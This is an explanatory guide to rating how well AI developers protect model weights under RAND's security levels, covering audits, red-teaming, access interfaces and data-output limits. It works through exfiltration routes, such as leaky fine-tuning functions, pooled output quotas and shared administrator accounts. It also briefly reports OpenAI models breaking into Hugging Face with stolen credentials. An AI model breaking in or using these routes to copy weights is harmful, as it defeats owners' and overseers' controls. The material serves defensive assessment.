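A hypothetical developer has 300 staff, nine of whom work in security. It wants to protect the weights of one model, a 1-terabyte file that it keeps on rented cloud servers. Customers use the model through a public API that the developer defends well. A researcher has copied the weights to a company laptop to examine parts of the model while travelling. The laptop can't run the model, but it holds the whole file.

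Suppose the laptop encrypts its drive and logs access to the weights, and the developer can show it meets every other control for SL1 and SL2. Suppose also that no customer runs the model on its own premises.

| Environment | Finding | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Meets every SL2 control | SL2 |
| Research | Meets SL2 on the servers, but one copy is on a laptop | SL1 |
| Internal deployment | Meets every SL2 control | SL2 |
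| Public API | Meets every SL2 control and some from SL3 | SL2 |
| On-premises | No copies | Not applicable |

The laptop is acceptable at SL1, which requires the developer to store the weights mainly with a cloud provider but allows some storage elsewhere. SL1 also requires encryption of at least 128 bits and a log of who accessed the weights, and staff should keep sensitive data on company devices. SL2 requires the developer to keep the weights exclusively on servers, so the research environment fails SL2 and the developer's attained level is SL1. Averaging the four results would give 1.75, which someone could easily round up to SL2.

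Encrypting the laptop is not equivalent to keeping the weights on a server, though the developer might argue that it is. Encryption would help if a thief took the laptop while it was switched off. But when the researcher is logged in, malicious software running under that account could read the file, and the researcher probably uses the same laptop for email and hotel Wi-Fi. RAND's experts gave a lone professional a 60 to 80 percent chance of making progress by tricking staff at an average company with SL1 protections. This developer is better protected than that, but a successful trick could give the attacker direct access to the weights.

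The developer can fix this by deleting the copy, but it also has to check whether the laptop's automatic backup contains another. If no other copies turn up, the developer's attained level rises to SL2 because the easiest route to the weights is gone, even though most of its security is unchanged.

Reaching SL3 would take far more. Among other things, RAND asks for a security team of at least 24 people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. With 300 staff, the developer needs a team of 24, so it would have to add 15 people. The 5 percent figure is larger only for companies with more than 480 staff. At SL4, the team would need about 100 people, a third of the developer's current workforce.

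A developer with 23 capable people could reasonably claim an equivalent to SL3's headcount requirement, because the headcount itself doesn't give a thief a way in. A team of nine has a weaker claim. SL3 also requires continuous attempts to break into the company's own systems and regular manual review of sensitive interactions, and nine people would struggle to do all this along with their existing work. The well-defended API doesn't help, because none of its controls adds to the team or protects the research servers from an insider.

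### Why a certificate is not a level

Many companies already hold security certificates, and RAND refers to several existing frameworks in its benchmarks. The frameworks in the table all come from the US government. The table uses RAND's descriptions from 2024, when the Department of Defense was still defining the requirements for CMMC Level 3.

| Framework | What it covers | Where it appears in the levels |
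|---|---|---|
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the cybersecurity agency CISA | Stages in moving away from trusting users and devices merely because they are inside the network | "Traditional" stage at SL1, "Initial" at SL2, "Advanced" at SL3, "Optimal" at SL4 |
| NIST SP 800-171, from the national standards institute | Contractors' protection of sensitive but unclassified government information | SL3, or equivalent measures |
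| CMMC 2.0 Level 3, from the Department of Defense | Contractors' protection of the same kind of information against persistent, capable attackers | SL3, once the requirements are final |
| FedRAMP High | Security assessment and monitoring of cloud services for the federal government | SL4 |

Each framework is one item on a much longer list of controls. A developer that has put all of NIST SP 800-171 in place has met one of the 40 or so controls that SL3 adds. It may also have met others, since the framework overlaps with RAND's lists, but the assessor has to check them. SL3 also limits how staff may interact with the weights and how many requests a customer can make per second. These controls are specific to AI models, so a framework for protecting government documents is unlikely to include them.

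Certificates also cover only a defined set of systems. If the invented developer's cloud servers had a FedRAMP High certificate, that would be good evidence of the servers' security, but not of the laptop's.

Conversely, a developer can reach a level without any certificate. RAND wants SL4 developers to have controls comparable to FedRAMP High but doesn't require certification. It also adopts CMMC's security measures but not its official assessment. At SL5, it asks for protection equivalent to that of some of the US government's most closely guarded secrets but doesn't require government accreditation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also cites government security documents, including FedRAMP's baseline and a specification for rooms that handle secret intelligence.

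There is also some evidence that meeting official requirements doesn't stop the strongest attackers. RAND cites an American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States. RAND concludes that the requirements and resources for those sectors aren't enough to protect them consistently against foreign states. This is a reason not to treat a certificate as proof of SL4, though it doesn't show that any particular framework is weak, since some operators may not have followed the rules.

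If a certificate is recent and covers the right systems, the assessor can still save work by using its findings for the controls that overlap with RAND's. RAND also labels its categories with codes from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that many companies follow. A company that already organises its records by those codes can quickly find the relevant records.

### What a weights rating leaves out

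A developer with well-protected weights can still have its knowledge of how to build models stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate scale for this on 20 July 2026. It covers "algorithmic insights", which are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. For example, someone who stole the method of training models on human feedback before it was published wouldn't have gained a working model, but they could have used the method to improve every model they trained afterwards.

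The scale has five levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. To develop it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including getting an employee to reveal something in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former employees.

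Many defences for weights rely on the file being large, so they do little to protect insights. Even at SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network. That would be a small part of a large model, but an important idea may fit into a few sentences. An employee could memorise it or mention it at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it.

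Each insight level includes the controls of the weight level with the same number. A developer could sensibly have SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, to use an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The reverse, ISL4 with SL2, would not make sense, because ISL4 includes the SL4 controls and because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The invented developer could therefore claim at most ISL1 while the laptop copy exists.

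A weights rating also doesn't cover a model's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with it. An attacker who corrupts the training data could change the model's behaviour without stealing anything, and RAND leaves this out of its list of attacks. Some controls help against both theft and tampering. At SL3, for instance, the developer compares its security software with a trusted master copy. RAND notes that developers could extend these checks to other parts of the system, but SL3 doesn't require this.

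Availability, meaning whether the model works when people need it, can get worse as the rating rises. At SL5, staff may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault. Nobody can recover a lost key to the weights either, so the data it protects would be permanently lost. These rules make theft harder, but a hospital or power company that depended on the model might prefer a lower level.

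The rating also depends on where the developer is. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. Two companies with identical controls could therefore deserve different ratings against OC4 and OC5 attackers. An assessor should state in the profile whether the attackers considered include the developer's own government.

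## What counts as evidence that a control works

Suppose a developer reports that it meets the SL2 requirement to encrypt stored weights. The developer could mean that its policy requires encryption, that its servers encrypt the weights, that every copy is encrypted, or that an attacker who reached the servers still couldn't read the weights. An assessor needs different evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
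|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A dated document that names who is responsible | Nobody follows it |
| The control is installed | The assessor reads the server's settings directly, then opens a stored file and finds it unreadable | Other servers may have different settings |
| It covers every copy of the weights | The assessor compares the list of copies with the list of encrypted storage, and searches for copies on neither | An attacker may be able to get the key |
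| It holds against a capable attacker | Skilled testers with an employee's login try to get readable weights and fail | A stronger attacker may succeed, or someone may change the system later |

Good evidence for one claim can't replace missing evidence for another. If testers spend three months failing to break into the main server, the developer has learned nothing about a forgotten backup drive.

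A policy is easiest to put into practice when software enforces it. From SL3, RAND asks developers to enforce security policies through code wherever feasible, instead of relying on people to follow instructions. It gives the example of millions of emails meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, that went to addresses in Mali because people typed .ml. A mail system that blocks the wrong ending can prevent this more reliably than telling staff to type carefully. Enforcement through code is also easier to assess, because checking a setting is quicker than finding out whether 300 people follow a rule.

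### What developers have to test at each level

RAND's testing requirements become much more demanding as the levels rise. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Level | Who tests | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer's own security team | Looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation | Reviews the system and tries to break in before the developer considers it secure |
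| SL3 | An elite, well-funded outside team, and the developer's own team continuously | The outside team gets the design, the code, employee credentials and any other access it needs for a test. Testers also try to get into the buildings |
| SL4 | An outside team with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, plus continuing internal research | Software and people inside the protected setup try to get data out of it |
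| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists | Searches for zero-days and other flaws that might affect the system |

Giving testers employee credentials at SL3 matters because OC3 includes insiders, and a test that begins outside the company can't show what a disgruntled researcher could do. Giving them the design and code saves them time, because they can look for flaws during the months a criminal gang might spend working out how the system fits together.

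At SL4, the developer places software inside the protected setup that tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. Some security specialists call this blue-dye testing. If the software gets through, the setup is less isolated than the developer thought. Because the test runs continually, it can catch an accidentally opened connection that a yearly review might miss for months. People also search for ways out by hand, starting from the server that holds the weights, because the software tries only the routes programmed into it.

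A test that finds nothing is good evidence only if the testers would probably have found a flaw. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a control has a serious flaw. If the testers would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 17 percent. If they would find it only 20 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 44 percent, even though the report might look identical.

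Companies in the payment card industry use external scanning tools to show that they meet the industry's security standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes research which found that some of these scanners didn't consistently detect known flaws. As a result, some companies received certificates despite significant weaknesses.

Even a very good red team is smaller than an OC4 operation, which has 100 people working for a year. Mitch and colleagues found from the websites of several commercial providers that their tests typically last two to three months. RAND asks for "substantial funding" for the SL3 team without giving a figure. An assessor should therefore record how many people tested the system, how long they had, and what access they started with. If ten people tested an SL4 system for three months, the claim that it would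 stop 100 people for a year still depends partly on judgement.

### Independent security layers

Since testers will miss some flaws, RAND also asks for independent security layers, each of which still works if the others fail. The number required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5 because attackers in the higher classes have more zero-days.

If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the attacker has a 9 percent chance of getting through two layers (0.3 × 0.3) and about a 0.8 percent chance of getting through four (0.3^4). The 30 percent figure is only an illustration, as RAND doesn't estimate how often layers fail.

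Now suppose one administrator account can switch off every layer, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking it over. With four layers, the attacker's overall chance of success becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^4, or about 10.7 percent.

| Layers | Attacker's chance if the layers are independent | Attacker's chance if one account controls them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
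| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

The attacker's chance of success can't fall below 10 percent while the account remains, however many layers the developer adds. Going from four layers to eight lowers it by only 0.7 percentage points. Keeping four layers and halving the risk to the account would lower it to about 5.8 percent and would probably cost much less.

Besides an administrator account, a shared cause might be an operating system, a supplier or an engineer that both layers depend on. Single sign-on, where staff use one login for many systems, can be another. RAND recommends it from SL1 because fewer login systems give attackers fewer targets, but if every layer trusts the same login service, an attacker who controls that service may get through them all. An assessor can look for shared causes by asking which single account, product or person could defeat two layers at once.

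Reviewers might test one layer separately by giving the testers control of the login system and checking whether a hardware limit on outgoing data still keeps the weights inside. If the testers had to get past every layer in order, the first might stop them and leave the rest untested.

Adding layers makes the review harder to pass, because one failed layer counts as a failure of the whole system. If each layer has a 30 percent chance of failing its test, at least one of four will fail about 76 percent of the time, and at least one of eight about 94 percent of the time. So a system that would let an attacker through less than 1 percent of the time would usually fail its review.

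This rule makes sense as a check on whether the developer has as many working layers as it claims, though it seems perverse as a way to estimate the chance of theft. SL4 requires four layers, and a developer with four layers, one of them broken, has only three that work. The rule also makes the developer repair a broken layer while the others are still protecting the weights.

The rule is still very demanding. To have a 90 percent chance of passing with eight layers, a developer would need each layer to fail its test no more than about 1.3 percent of the time. A developer that tests its own layers would therefore be tempted to test them leniently.

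### Self-assessment, outside audits and government testing

A developer's own staff know its systems best and can check them cheaply and often. But they may be wrong about their own work, or have reasons to make it look better than it is. Mitch and colleagues compared seven US compliance regimes (their table lists eight) from other industries, including those for nuclear power, health records and defence contracting.

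In the early years of HIPAA, the US law that protects health information, the government relied mainly on self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread noncompliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also initially let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019, audits of a sample found that contractors didn't consistently have the required controls, and some lacked multifactor authentication. The department now requires independent assessments for many contractors under the second version of CMMC, the scheme RAND refers to at SL3.

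These failure rates probably don't apply to leading AI developers. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, many of them small and without security staff, whereas a large AI company can afford a specialist team. But some of the missing controls were as basic as multifactor authentication, which is an SL1 requirement and easy to check. A developer's unsupported word is therefore even weaker evidence for something as complicated as independent layers.

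Outside audits can also fail. A government inspector found in 2024 that HIPAA audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic health records. The number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, became so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. An AI audit scheme with too few qualified auditors could also be too narrow or too slow.

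Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the covered organisations are. Their evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that organisations often fall short of requirements that nobody independently checks.

Unlike private testers, some government red teams can use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of particular states, which is especially relevant to SL4. Their tests may also last longer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months on one assessment of a federal agency, several times as long as a typical commercial test. Government teams already offer free testing to some private organisations, including defence contractors, and Mitch and colleagues suggest extending it to American AI developers.

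Government red teams are also short of staff, and CISA's red team lost people in early 2025. Developers may worry that a test would expose trade secrets, attract more government scrutiny or disrupt their work. A developer that counts its own government among its possible attackers has another reason to hesitate.

Mitch and colleagues propose starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the government's testers work openly with the company's defenders. The exercise can show whether a barrier holds and help the defenders improve. It is weaker evidence that the defenders would notice a real attack, because during the exercise they know when to look.

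It makes sense for most developers to use all three. Staff can check settings every day, outside auditors can check the staff's claims and test the controls, and government teams can focus on the few developers that claim to protect against attacks by states.

### How much confidence an audit gives

Audits differ greatly in depth, so readers can't learn much from the words "independently audited" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions.

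| Level | Length | What the auditors get | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | API access to versions of one system, some internal information and written statements from the company | Possible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Deeper access to one or more systems, security documents, records of computing use, information on past incidents and interviews with staff | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
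| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | Full access to the inner workings of models, more continuous monitoring and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, so that auditors can detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The AAL numbers measure confidence in the conclusion rather than the level of protection, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is very poor. There is no reason to pair AAL-2 with SL2. If anything, a claim to SL4 needs more assurance than a claim to SL2, because a wrong rating could leave a much more dangerous model exposed.

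An AAL-1 audit is weak evidence about the security of weights. Auditors can use API access to study how a model responds, but not to find out who can copy the file. They depend heavily on what managers tell them about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, auditors can question staff and check documents against each other. Records of computing use may also reveal training runs or deployments that the company didn't mention, and therefore copies of the weights missing from its list.

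Brundage and colleagues say that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The AAL-2 tests they describe also focus mostly on how models behave and whether the company ran its evaluations properly, so an AAL-2 audit wouldn't replace the SL3 red team, whose members try to reach the weights with an employee's credentials.

Auditors can also be right about everything they examined and still give the wrong impression of a company's security. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Auditors might examine the main product but miss custom weights the company keeps in a customer's data centre, or find that the public API is well defended but miss the exposed storage behind it. Their report may also go out of date when someone changes a setting the following week.

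They recommend that audit reports state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A rating for weight security could, for example, lapse when the developer moves the weights to a new data centre or gives another team access. Such a condition would be more useful than a fixed yearly expiry date, because a developer can change its systems a lot in a month.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and research into other ways of paying auditors.

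### How much to disclose

People outside the company bear much of the risk from stolen weights, so they have a reasonable claim to know how well the company protects those weights. Publicity can also push organisations to improve. The US health department publishes a list of health data breaches that affect more than 500 people, and the US nuclear regulator posts its enforcement actions online. Mitch and colleagues think this pressure works best on organisations that depend on public trust.

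A detailed account of a developer's defences would help a thief plan around them, and a public list of unrepaired gaps would help even more. At SL4, RAND tells developers to treat important details of how they protect the weights as sensitive, and to have several security and monitoring systems that most employees can't see.

The case for secrecy supports keeping details from the public, but not from auditors. Defences at SL3 shouldn't depend on their design staying secret, since the benchmark allows for attackers who know the system very well. A developer that says its security is too sensitive for any outsider to examine can't meet SL3, because the outside red team needs the design and code.

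Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public summary of a weight security rating could include the level, the date, the environments covered, who did the testing and how long they spent on it. It could leave out where the weights are, which products protect them and how the testers got through any layer that failed.

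Developers can also learn from each other's failures without knowing whose they were. In October 2023 CISA and the National Security Agency published a list of common security mistakes at large organisations, based on many government assessments. A similar list for AI developers would reveal little confidential information, although with so few leading companies, readers might guess which one had a particular problem.

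### Audit laws and pledges

Brundage and colleagues find that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all fully include information security among the risks they cover. But that doesn't mean they require developers to reach a particular security level or to let anyone try to steal the weights.

The same caution applies to measures that directly concern audits, such as Illinois SB 315 and California's AB 1405, which deals with a registry of auditors. A registry can help a developer find an auditor, but an audit is good evidence about the security of the weights only if it covers every place that holds them and the auditors can test the defences themselves.

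In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could improve on self-assessment, particularly if the auditor reports to the board rather than to the managers responsible for security. But an external auditor who only reviews policies would provide much weaker evidence than one who brings in a red team.

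Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Someone who works inside a company for months has a better chance than a visiting auditor of noticing a new copy of the weights or a change to the access rules. This would help only if the evaluators' job included security as well as model behaviour.

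Embedded evaluators could also become a security risk, since an outsider might bribe them or steal their credentials. Because SL4 keeps third parties away from the weights, the evaluators would have to use the model through permitted interfaces, which make copying the weights difficult. The developer would have to monitor their access as it does its employees'.

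## Access to the weights: requirements and common gaps

Customers, engineers and outside evaluators can all use a model without being able to copy its weights, and the higher security levels depend on this. As the level rises, fewer people can read the weights directly, and everyone else has to work through software or hardware that makes copying difficult.

The table summarises the access rules that each of RAND's benchmarks adds or tightens.

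| Level | Who may reach the weights | How they reach them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Groups of employees whose role requires it | A personal account, with a password and a code from a text message or app |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, which can include the whole development team | Weights only on servers, decryption keys in a managed system, a physical security key for each login |
| SL3 | At most 100 people through an output-limited environment, 50 in an isolated room, and 20 who can make copies. No third-party service | Permitted interfaces only, with permissions that expire |
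| SL4 | No third parties at all | Physically separate storage, reached through simple special-purpose hardware that limits how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Nobody may work with the system alone | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that run the model but can't release the weights |

At SL1, the developer assigns access by role. RAND's examples are engineering, human resources and IT. Role-based access is easy to manage, but a role as broad as "engineering" probably gives some people access they never use.

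At SL2, the developer also encrypts the weights, so an attacker who gets around a server's permission settings still can't read them. The developer keeps the decryption keys in a separate system, which releases a key only to someone who has proved who they are. Staff must use their physical security key for every sensitive interaction, or at least for any that comes more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, after they last used it. Someone who takes over an employee's open session therefore can't do much until the employee touches the security key again. The whole relevant development team may still have access, which at a large company could mean hundreds of people.

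The requirements change most at SL3, where the attackers include insiders. Staff can no longer open the weights as an ordinary file, and everyone's permissions lapse unless someone renews them. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND admits may cause significant delays.

RAND's two-person rule at SL3 applies to changes to sensitive code, because anyone who can rewrite an interface can remove its limits. RAND says staff must have no way around it, such as a button that forces a change through or direct access to the underlying files. The rule is stricter for copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copy.

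SL4 adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect. Without this delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

### Three ways to use the weights at SL3

RAND suggests three interfaces for SL3, though a security team may add others or decide that some of these aren't strong enough. The three differ in how much freedom they give researchers and in what stops researchers from taking the weights.

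The most restrictive interface is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a function can accept text and return the model's answer. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two functions. One takes an input that has been converted into numbers and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients, which are numbers describing how that output should change, and uses them to calculate the gradients for the input. Trusted researchers can use these functions to train the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers, without seeing the weights.

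The review is hard because a function can leak the weights without being designed to copy them. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight when given its position. A 1-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight has 500 billion weights. A program that called this function a million times a second could collect them all in under six days. Researchers also can't be allowed to choose their own loss function (the formula that scores how wrong the model's output is), because an engineer could easily write one whose results reveal the weights.

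Many research projects need more freedom than this. In an output-limited environment, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but very little data can come out. RAND's example server has one connection for uploading code and data, and another that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour.

This suits much of interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour, but researchers would have to run the whole analysis on the server and send back only a small table or graph. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, sending out all the numbers for one token would take five hours. RAND notes that developers may need new software for this, partly so that researchers don't accidentally use up their allowance.

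The researcher who copied the hypothetical developer's weights to a laptop could probably have worked in such an environment instead, even while travelling, and kept only the results on the laptop.

In an isolated room, engineers can run any code and look at as much output as they want. The computers have no outside network connection and no working ports, and guards or other checks stop people from bringing electronic devices in or out. This is the best option for work that needs unmodified debugging tools, but it costs more and is hard to provide for many people. Its security also depends on nobody being able to carry much out in their head or on paper, which is a reasonable assumption for weights, since even 100 gigabytes would fill about 33 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. RAND is less confident that guards can always spot a hidden digital device.

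All three interfaces lose their value if there is an easier way to access the model. For sufficiently capable models, RAND therefore rules out any separate API that avoids the usual limits or monitoring. An unrestricted API for trusted staff would break this rule even if customers couldn't reach it.

### How much data can leave

For the output-limited environment, RAND suggests that the total output should be less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. The server in its example meets this easily for a 1-terabyte model. At 400 kilobytes an hour, it releases about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent. (RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes per second, so RAND appears to have meant bytes. A team that set its equipment to 100 bits would give researchers only about a ninth of the intended output.)

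RAND also suggests giving approved researchers a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and capping the number of such accounts at, for example, 50. Those limits allow more than the 1 percent guideline does. In a year, one account could export 12 gigabytes, or 1.2 percent of the model, and all 50 could export 600 gigabytes, or 60 percent.

The margin is smaller still, because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size, which for this model means 100 gigabytes or less. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to transfer that amount out.

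| Limit | Output per year | Share of a 1 TB model | Time to export 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 guideline of 1 percent a year | 10 GB | 1% | 10 years |
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 28.5 years |
| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 8 years and 4 months |
| Fifty accounts with 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 2 months |
| SL4 limit of 5 percent a year | 50 GB | 5% | 2 years |
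| SL5 limit of 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 2 months |

Even the tenfold reduction may not be enough. A thief who took a quarter of the weights and kept only 4 of the 16 bits in each would need to export 62.5 gigabytes. The thief could do that in about 38 days by using all 50 quotas.

Fifty researchers are very unlikely to conspire to do this. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years, by which time the model would probably be worth little. The more realistic danger is an outsider who takes over many accounts at once or breaks the software that counts each person's usage. Individual quotas wouldn't help much then, so the server needs its own limit on total output.

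A developer could start with that total and divide it among its researchers. One percent of the 100-gigabyte useful size is 1 gigabyte a year, or 20 megabytes for each of 50 researchers. Many would find that far too little. RAND allows up to 100 people in this environment, double the 50 in the example. If all 100 had the monthly quota, they could export 1.2 terabytes a year, more than the entire file. A developer that wants generous quotas should therefore give them to very few people, or accept that it is relying on someone noticing the theft before it is complete.

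RAND also acknowledges that slow connections would no longer protect models if much smaller ones became dangerous. A 20-gigabyte model has a useful size of 2 gigabytes on the same assumption, and the example server could send out that much data in about seven months.

### Output limits at SL4 and SL5

SL4's limit of 5 percent a year is higher than SL3's 1 percent, but it applies more widely. It covers every continuous connection out of the place where the weights are stored, including those that carry answers to customers, while SL3's limit covers only the output-limited environment. SL4 also requires the developer to enforce the limit with hardware, such as cables that can only carry a small amount of data, because an attacker who has taken over all the software still can't make those cables faster.

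This limit is too low for a widely used chatbot. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, 50 gigabytes a year allows around 34 million tokens a day, or 68,000 answers of 500 tokens each. RAND allows a developer to run several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, but doesn't say whether the 5 percent applies to each setup or to all of them together. If it applies to each, 100 setups could release 5 terabytes a year, and an attacker who controlled them all could export 100 gigabytes in about a week. RAND says that setting this threshold accurately needs more research.

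An assessor who meets a claim of "5 percent" should therefore ask what the developer measured it against, and across how many copies.

SL5 allows 50 gigabytes a month, 12 times what SL4 allows for a 1-terabyte model, because its limit covers a different kind of transfer. Data leaves the isolated network only on rare occasions, on encrypted storage devices, after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. Each device may hold at most a hundredth as much data as the full weights, or 10 gigabytes for this model, so a thief would have to get ten full devices past the reviewers to take 100 gigabytes. The limit matters most if the reviewers fail, for example because a thief disguises weights as experimental results.

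The SL5 limit is a fixed amount, while the SL4 limit grows with the model's size. For a 10-terabyte model, SL4 would allow 500 gigabytes a year and SL5 would allow 600.

Reviewed transfers are too slow for a model that answers customers all day, so for production RAND proposes the same kind of sealed devices as for on-premises copies. These devices can only run and fine-tune the model. If the developer trains the model on the isolated network, it would load the weights into the devices there, and no other storage devices would be allowed to carry the weights out.

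### Common gaps in access control

Some of the most common research tools can't meet the SL3 rules. RAND points out that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, give the user full access to the weights and so don't fit any of the three interfaces. Researchers depend on these tools, so they may look for ways around a simple ban. The developer has to move the tools into an isolated room or adapt them to an output-limited server, and both take time and money. An assessor can find the gap by asking researchers to demonstrate their normal work instead of describing the official procedure.

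The same tools give people a reason to make extra copies. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected them to scale this back until the weights were only in data centres. Thiergart has unusually good contacts because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants American AI companies to have the option of deploying SL5. She named no company and gave no figures, so although her remark shows that the problem is plausible even at well-funded developers, it isn't evidence that any particular company had it in 2025 or has it now.

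A developer can have untracked copies of the weights on company servers at SL2 but not at SL3, so they become a gap when it moves up. The developer then has to find these copies, decide which ones people still need, and delete the rest.

Standing permissions build up in a similar way. An engineer may get access for a two-week project, move to another team and still have it a year later. SL2 requires the developer to remove unneeded permissions frequently, and SL3 requires permissions to expire. A simple check is to compare the list of people who can reach the weights with the access logs for the last three months. Anyone on the list who doesn't appear in the logs probably doesn't need standing access.

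Programs can also have access to the weights. A backup tool that can read every file on a server can read the weights stored there, even though it isn't one of the 100, 50 or 20 people allowed under RAND's caps. Starting at SL2, RAND asks developers to track what devices, services and processes can access, as well as what people can. An assessor who counts only employees may miss a software account that an attacker could use.

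These accounts are especially risky if someone exposes their credentials. An employee's account can require a physical security key as well as a password, but a program can't touch a physical key, so anyone who has its credentials can often use them from anywhere. RAND cites several accidental exposures. In 2022, Toyota suffered a data breach after publishing a secret key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In January 2023, a programmer scanned every package in PyPI, a public library of Python software, and found 57 working keys to Amazon's cloud services. Later that year, AI researchers at Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

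None of these examples is a known theft of a leading model's weights, and they are several years old. More recently, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials as well as software flaws.

### What Anthropic has published about its controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the measures the company introduced with the model Claude Opus 4, and describes its access controls in some detail. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's own standard and doesn't correspond exactly to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. The table compares the two on access.

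| RAND's SL3 benchmark | Anthropic's description in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| No standing access to the weights | Each request needs a physical security key, a justification and a second person's approval, and the permission times out |
| At least two people approve every change to sensitive code | Additional reviews for some changes, with Claude helping to review routine ones |
| Interfaces that make copying difficult, including strict output limits | "Preliminary" limits on the rate at which data can leave |
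| No third-party service has access | Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, including approval for access |
| Protection against insiders with significant access | Protection against "basic" insiders only |

The approval system is a strong control against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, because the attacker also needs a second person to agree. It covers access to the weights, so in this respect it goes beyond RAND's two-person rule for code. But the description gives no limit on how many employees may request access, and it doesn't specify whether an approved employee can read the whole file or has to use a restricted interface. An assessor would need both details before comparing the system with SL3.

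Anthropic's use of Claude in code review may also conflict with RAND's rule requiring approval by two people. The rule can still be met if Claude only helps human reviewers, but if its approval replaces one of theirs, an attacker who could manipulate the model might need to fool only one person.

The limits on outgoing data were at an early stage. Anthropic said it expected eventually to make them low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. This implies that they weren't yet that low in May 2025. Setting them up had already helped by forcing the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. Other developers could expect the same benefit, since they can't choose a sensible limit without knowing how much legitimate traffic they have.

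ASL-3 differs most from RAND's SL3 in its treatment of insiders. Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. People who have such access, or who can request it, are "sophisticated" insiders, and ASL-3 doesn't aim to stop them. RAND's headcount caps limit the number of these people. The approval system may still deter them, but Anthropic didn't claim that it would be enough.

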